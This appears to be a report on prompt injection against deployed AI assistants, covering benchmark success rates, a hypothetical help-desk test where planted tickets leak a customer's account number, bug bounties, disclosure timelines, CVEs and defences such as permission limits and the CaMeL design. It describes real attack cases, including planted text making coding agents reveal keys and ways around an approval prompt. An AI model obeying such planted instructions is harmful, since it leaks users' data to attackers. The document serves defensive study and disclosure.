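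OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and resists more than 97% of attacks on several indirect benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. These results are compatible with the 20.0% in Anthropic's table because OpenAI counted single attempts by an attacker whose work had helped train the model, while Anthropic allowed 15 attempts drawn from elsewhere. A buyer who compared 0.05% with 2.0% would rank the two models in the wrong order for the attacks that matter to a help desk.

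The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the earlier calculation, zero successes in 129 independent trials would still allow a true success rate of up to 2.3%, so the headline overstates the result. OpenAI describes prompt injection as a long-term challenge that will require continual work.

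Both companies have since released newer models. Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic, in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, disclosed that training the model to spot injections in tool results had made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user pasted. Anthropic caught this during development. A test that planted text only in tool results would have shown an improvement, even though those early versions would have been less safe for a help-desk employee who pasted a customer's email into the chat.

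### From a model's score to an application's security

Attack success rates against the same model can vary widely between applications. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%. For Opus 4.8, by contrast, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

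A company needs to know which model and safeguards its vendor uses, and in what setting the developer tested them. The vendor may run a cheaper version of the model whose success rate was published. According to a passage quoted on Schneier on Security, the other GPT-5.6 variants are less robust than Sol. The vendor may also add its own defences. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had beaten Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them against three systems that restrict what the agent may do. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, and the restrictions cut the agent's success at legitimate tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. The attacks were not adapted to these defences, so the true rates are probably higher.

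A model's score also doesn't measure how many attacks will arrive or how much harm each success would do. If strangers sent 10,000 planted emails as effective as those in Anthropic's test, about 20 would succeed on average at a rate of 0.2%. At Northmere, the harm from those 20 would depend on which accounts the assistant could open.

To estimate its risk, Northmere would have to plant tickets in its own system, with its actual filters and permissions in place, and count how often Mrs Hale's number leaked. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor replaced the model or Northmere connected a new tool.

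## How findings are reported and fixed

Northmere's testers would make their report more useful by opening with what an outsider could do, for example that anyone who can fill in the billing form can have another customer's account details sent to their own mailbox. A manager can judge how bad that is without knowing how language models work, and a developer can see which permission to look at first. The company would learn little from a report that "the chatbot can be injected", because the same is true of almost any assistant that reads strangers' text.

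### What a useful report contains

The rest of the report should let a developer repeat the test and choose a repair. Northmere's might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Northmere's entry |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | The assistant's release, the model behind it, its standing instructions and the filters that were on |
| Entry point | Public billing form, no login |
| What the employee does | Opens the ticket and asks for a summary |
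| Permissions used | Reading any customer's account; sending a reply without approval |
| Demonstrated effect | Mrs Hale's number reached an outside mailbox |
| Success rate | 4 of 200 tickets; in another 26 the assistant opened her account but sent nothing |
| Evidence | Tool logs for every run, the emails received, and comparison runs without the planted text |
| Proposed fix | Let the assistant open only the account of the customer who wrote the ticket, and require approval for replies |

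Logs matter more here than in a report on ordinary software, because a developer who submits the same ticket once will probably see nothing go wrong. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Copilot, asks researchers for the ID of the conversation where the attack worked. In its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked them how they expected the system to behave. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that security teams wrote the usual bounty rules for software whose specified behaviour is deterministic, and that an assistant that reads tickets has no comparable specification.

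Microsoft offers $8,000 for a high-quality report of a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, and $2,000 for a low-quality one.

The proposed fix should name a control, not just the planted sentence or the tool that carried the attack. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two Johns Hopkins University researchers, showed that text in pull requests and issues could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Anthropic responded by blocking one tool its agent had used. Guan would have preferred Anthropic to allow only the tools a security review needs. He thinks the attack would still work with different text, though he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

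### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the vendor about a flaw privately and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. Anthropic promises in its bounty policy of May 2026 to acknowledge a report within three business days. The vendor's staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the attack, deciding whether it is a security flaw, and sending it to the team that can fix it.

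Triage can go wrong because a language model's results can vary from run to run, which makes a failure to reproduce an attack weak evidence that it doesn't work. If an attack works one time in ten, someone who tries it five times will more often than not see only failures. GitHub first told Guan that his finding was a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid him $500, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

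The vendor may also send the report to the wrong team. A researcher known as Wunderwuzzi showed that planted instructions could make Claude upload a user's private data to the attacker's account. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic first classed this as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability, then acknowledged that such leaks were in scope. The confusion is understandable because the attack works through the model's behavior, but a team that handles harmful answers may have no authority over where the software can send files.

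Staff next score the severity, partly by asking what else the attacker could have taken. Anthropic asked Guan whether his method could also steal GitHub tokens. When he confirmed that it could, the company raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100.

After a fix, testers should retest the application. Replaying the original attack shows only that this exact text no longer works, which could be because a filter recognises the wording or because the model happened to refuse. Testers should also reword the attack, try another entry point and try another way to get data out, with enough attempts to detect an attack that still succeeds at the earlier rate. They can then check the tool log to see whether the database blocked access to Mrs Hale's account or only a filter stopped the email. They should also check that the assistant can still answer an ordinary billing question,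 because a fix that makes it useless will soon be removed.

Few published retests report how many adapted attacks the testers tried against the fix. Zenity resent its emails to its Copilot Studio agent the day after Microsoft's fix, and the reporter of the Rovo link flaw checked Atlassian's fix, but neither published such a count.

Publication warns customers and lets other vendors look for the same weakness. Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days before they publish, whether or not a fix is ready. Anthropic's policy sets no such limit and asks researchers to disclose nothing until the company gives written permission. This protects users while the company works on a fix. But if a vendor stopped replying, as Cline did, a researcher following such a rule could never warn anyone. Agreeing on a publication date avoids this problem, and researchers can still leave out the text of the working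 attack.

### CVE numbers and severity scores

A CVE number lets customers check whether they run an affected version of a product, but customers of a hosted service do not choose a version, because the vendor updates the service for them. The ShareLeak record that Microsoft supplied to MITRE has a dash in place of the affected version. Microsoft reserved the number on 30 December 2025 and published the record on 22 January 2026, a week after the fix, when customers had nothing to install.

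STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) gives a 1.4% probability that attackers will exploit ShareLeak in the next 30 days. Security teams use such forecasts to decide which of their own machines to patch first. This one is of little practical use, because if Microsoft's fix works, no unpatched copies remain to attack.

The CVSS score has a different weakness, in that it doesn't record how often an attack succeeds. Assessors grade the complexity of an attack as low or high, and ShareLeak's is low. They could grade an unreliable attack as high, but then an email that works half the time would get the same grade as one that works once in 500 attempts. The score also describes a product in general, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what each customer has connected to the agent. Customers can adjust the score to their own circumstances, but this helps only those who already know what their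 agents can open.

Microsoft uses its own scale alongside CVSS and rates injection by its result. A flaw is "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or use that user's privileges, without any action by the user. It is "important", one grade lower, if the user has to click something. These ratings are closer to what a customer needs to know, but assessors still have to use judgement. SearchLeak needed a click, which suggests a rating of "important", but Microsoft rated it "critical". The company describes the scale as guidance and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

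CVE numbers are still useful. Guan's findings concerned components that projects add to their GitHub workflows, often pinned to a particular version. The Next Web reports that none of the three vendors issued a CVE number or a public advisory, so scanning software could not alert users who were still on an old version. Customers of a hosted service can at least search for a CVE number, and it gives them a reason to check their logs from before the fix.

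### What the bounty programmes pay for

All four of the largest assistant developers exclude some kinds of injection from their rewards, and they draw the line in different places.

| Company | What qualifies | What does not | Stated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | Injection that harms the security of another user | Injection that affects only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt | Up to $8,000 in the injection category |
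| Google | Changing a victim's account or data; leaking sensitive information | Jailbreaks and other problems with content | Up to $20,000 for changes, $15,000 for leaks |
| OpenAI (safety programme) | Outside text that hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic | A working attack on its infrastructure or code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 if the report leads only to a documentation change |

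Press accounts of the rules for Google's AI bug bounty seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections are out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes two among its examples of attacks that qualify: planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door, and planted text that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. The most likely explanation is that Google rejects reports that a model said something it should not have, but pays when an injection leads to an unapproved action or a leak. Google made the bounty a separate programme in October 2025, and its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that the change came with clearer rules for researchers.

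Anthropic's policy never mentions prompt injection, so researchers have to work out whether a finding is a flaw in the code or an issue of "model content and responses". Anthropic's own staff first got this wrong in Wunderwuzzi's case. Jailbreaks go to a separate program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which rewards general methods of getting past Anthropic's safeguards.

OpenAI is the only one of the four to set a minimum success rate, which is 50%. This makes triage easy, because staff will usually see the attack work within a few tries, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works one time in ten falls well below the threshold, yet an outsider who can send ten emails will more often than not succeed at least once. OpenAI may still accept such reports, since it also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents where the harm is plausible and material.

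Because most injections have the same underlying cause, two further rules could matter a great deal if a vendor read them broadly. Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and Microsoft may reject reports of patterns for which it is already investigating a broad remedy. Anthropic, for example, is reworking the prompt that asks users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to approve commands, and it warns in its policy that new ways around that prompt will probably count as duplicates. This is fair to a vendor that is making a real repair, but it reduces the incentive to look for more flaws until the repair is done.

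The programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies use, closed in March 2026, but Microsoft may still reward reports under its standard policy. The programme excluded flaws that Microsoft could address by changing only the documentation. Anthropic pays $100 for flaws of that kind.

### How long fixes took

The table counts the days from the first private report to the fix. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention no CVE number.

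| Case | Days to fix | CVE number | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI triage workflow | 4 or fewer | None reported | The workflow |
| Cline triage workflow | 39 | None reported | Removed the workflow and replaced credentials |
| ForcedLeak | 42 | None reported | Recovered a domain and enforced an allowlist |
| ShadowLeak | About 7 weeks | None reported | How ChatGPT handles web addresses |
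| ShareLeak | 52 | CVE-2026-21520 | Not public |
| Zenity's emails to Copilot Studio | 62 | None reported | Probably a classifier |
| SalesBleed | 78 for the link check, 112 for everything | None reported | Link check, labels and confirmation in Slack |
| ZombieAgent | 81 | None reported | Not public |
| EchoLeak | About 4 months | CVE-2025-32711 | Reportedly, options to restrict the use of outside email |
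| RovoBlast | 246 | None reported | Not public |
| Instructions in a file (Rovo) | No fix confirmed after 77 | None reported | Nothing announced |
| PipeLeak | No report date | None by April 2026 | Confirmation before emails |
| SearchLeak | No report date | CVE-2026-42824 | Not public |

The ForcedLeak dates come from Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025). ShareLeak's 52 days run from 24 November 2025, when Capsule reported the flaw, according to Claw Times. If Capsule instead reported it shortly before Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, the fix took about 41 days.

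Cato's test on Atlassian and AppOmni's on ServiceNow are missing because neither vendor announced a specific fix.

These figures are a poor way to rank vendors, because Google only had to edit a workflow file in its own project, while Salesforce had to enforce a new rule for every customer. A quick fix may also be too narrow. The figures are more useful for setting deadlines. Most of the dated fixes arrived within 90 days, and the exceptions were EchoLeak, RovoBlast and the last of the SalesBleed changes. All three CVE numbers are for Microsoft products, so a customer who searched the catalogue for injection flaws would wrongly conclude that Microsoft's products had nearly all of them.

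### Filtering text and training models

A filter is the quickest fix to add, because a vendor can put it in front of an application without redesigning anything. In the LLMail-Inject contest, a language model that judged each email caught nearly all the attacks, far more than simpler classifiers did. But a judging model adds delay and expense to every message, and any filter will sometimes block a genuine customer. Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still, and David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against them in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

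Developers can also mark outside text as data or add warnings to the model's standing instructions. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking the text made injection harder. After Guan's report, Google added warnings, which Guan calls "guardrail prompts", to its agent's instructions. He objects that the agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who gets past the warnings can do as much harm as before.

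Training has produced the largest measured gains, such as the fall in successful attacks between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Customers get this benefit by switching to the newer model, often at a higher price. But only the developer can do the training, and it may move the weakness elsewhere, as happened when early versions of Opus 5.5 became more likely to follow instructions in pasted text.

### Cutting permissions and closing exits

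Cutting a model's permissions limits what an attacker can do even when the model obeys them. EduBot's filters failed, but it had no student records to disclose. David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a ticket from a member of the public could then do only what that person may do.

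At Northmere, this rule would let the assistant search the public help pages but not open Mrs Hale's account. The assistant also couldn't open the account of the customer who wrote the ticket unless the company had verified the customer's identity, because anyone can type a name into a form. The rule is safe, but it removes much of the reason for having the assistant. The Record quotes an acknowledgement in the same discussion that the approach would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

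Restricting where an assistant can send data disrupts its work less than restricting what it can read, but it gives administrators more to do. When Salesforce enforced its allowlist of web addresses in September 2025, TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned that customers had to list every outside domain their agents used or face disruption. To avoid this, administrators may approve more domains than necessary. They also have to keep checking the list, because approved domains can become unsafe or forward data elsewhere. ForcedLeak depended on an approved domain that had expired, and EchoLeak on an approved service that passed requests on to other sites.

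### Asking a person first

Human confirmation stops an unapproved action only if the person understands what the assistant is about to do and the assistant cannot act without asking. Anthropic is reworking Claude Code's approval prompt in response to reports of ways to run commands without triggering it. If a user turns on automatic acceptance of edits, the company considers the resulting file changes that user's responsibility.

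A useful confirmation request names the recipient and the records involved. Northmere's employee would learn almost nothing from "Send reply?", but most people would stop if they saw "Send Mrs Hale's account number to an address that is not hers?" Ordinary software can fill in those details without relying on the model's description.

### Separating control from untrusted data

The most ambitious kind of fix changes how the application works, so that a stranger's text can never determine which tools it calls. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, describes one such design, called CaMeL. It would work roughly as follows in Northmere's help desk.

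1. The employee asks for a reply to a ticket. A first model sees this request but not the ticket, and writes a short program: read the ticket, look up the account linked to its author, draft an answer.
2. A second model reads the ticket and extracts what the program needs, such as the subject of the question. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
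4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against the company's rules. One rule might be that details from an account may go only to the address on that account.

If the ticket contains a request for Mrs Hale's details, the second model may well be fooled, but it can only return misleading text. The program has no step that looks up her account, and the software would block sending her details to a stranger, so the protection does not depend on either model recognising an attack.

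On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss seems modest, but a company also has to write rules for every tool, keep them up to date and pay for the extra model calls. If the rules are too strict, the software will keep asking employees for permission, and they may stop reading the requests. Other systems that restrict what agents may do, such as those Damianakis and Psounis tested, have had greater drawbacks.

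CaMeL does not prevent harm when an employee acts on a false summary from the second model. In that case, no tool does anything unusual for the rules to block.

### Containment or protection by design

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. Filters, training and markers try to separate instructions from data, but the model itself does not distinguish between them. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, organisations should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what those attacks can do, and they should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

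He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which attackers had known about since the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few had protected them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

Supporters of protection by design can accept nearly all of this. CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions before the untrusted text arrives, much as a programmer protects a database by fixing the command before adding the visitor's text. The model itself remains as easy to confuse as before. David C himself cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on mitigating injection through design, and recommends safeguards that do not rely on a language model. Both sides agree that the model will sometimes be fooled, and differ mainly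 over how much useful work a system designed on that assumption can do.

Whether a fixed plan is suitable probably depends on the task. It suits Northmere's help desk, because nearly every billing question needs the same few steps. It doesn't suit a research agent, which has to read one page before it can know which to open next, or an assistant told to "do whatever this email asks", whose job is to follow the sender's instructions. For these tasks, containment is the realistic aim, and the NCSC's advice on monitoring becomes more important. David C recommends logging the model's input, output and tool calls, and investigating failed calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early attempts may show up as errors.

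David C advises organisations to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their products reduce it. A supplier of a CaMeL-like system could still reasonably claim that it prevents certain actions, provided the supplier also lists the rules that guarantee depends on.

### Who publishes the findings

Most of the published attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. Zenity, which found SalesBleed, advertises a product in *Salesforce Agentforce Security Platform* that maps what Agentforce agents can access and looks for unusual behaviour. A notice on its *Salesforce Security* page says the company has raised $125 million. Capsule announced ShareLeak on the day it launched. These companies have good reason to look hard for flaws, and many of these cases would have stayed hidden without them. They also gain when readers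 believe that the danger is widespread and that vendors' own fixes do not work.

A reader can allow for this by separating what the researchers did from what they concluded. The vendor can check a claim that a planted email made an agent send out a file. If the vendor reproduced the attack, paid a bounty for it or issued a fix, the claim is probably sound, because vendors have little reason to confirm flaws that do not exist. Vendors seldom check claims about how many companies are exposed or what criminals are about to do. Radware, for example, claimed that attackers were already exploiting the weakness it described, but named no victim.

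The recommended remedy is the part of a report that calls for the most caution, because Cato, Invariant Labs and Capsule each proposed a control that their own product provides. Some of these are good controls, but a customer should first check whether an existing setting would do the same job. In Zenity's Copilot Studio test, a rule against sending email outside the company would have been enough.

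Vendors have the opposite incentive. A company that sells an assistant benefits from calling a flaw a design choice, fixing it without an advisory, or choosing the benchmark on which its model does best. The NCSC has no product to sell, but its article is an argument and reports no new tests. The most useful evidence would be a retest by someone paid by neither the finder nor the vendor, with the number of attempts stated. The published accounts of the cases in the table do not include one.
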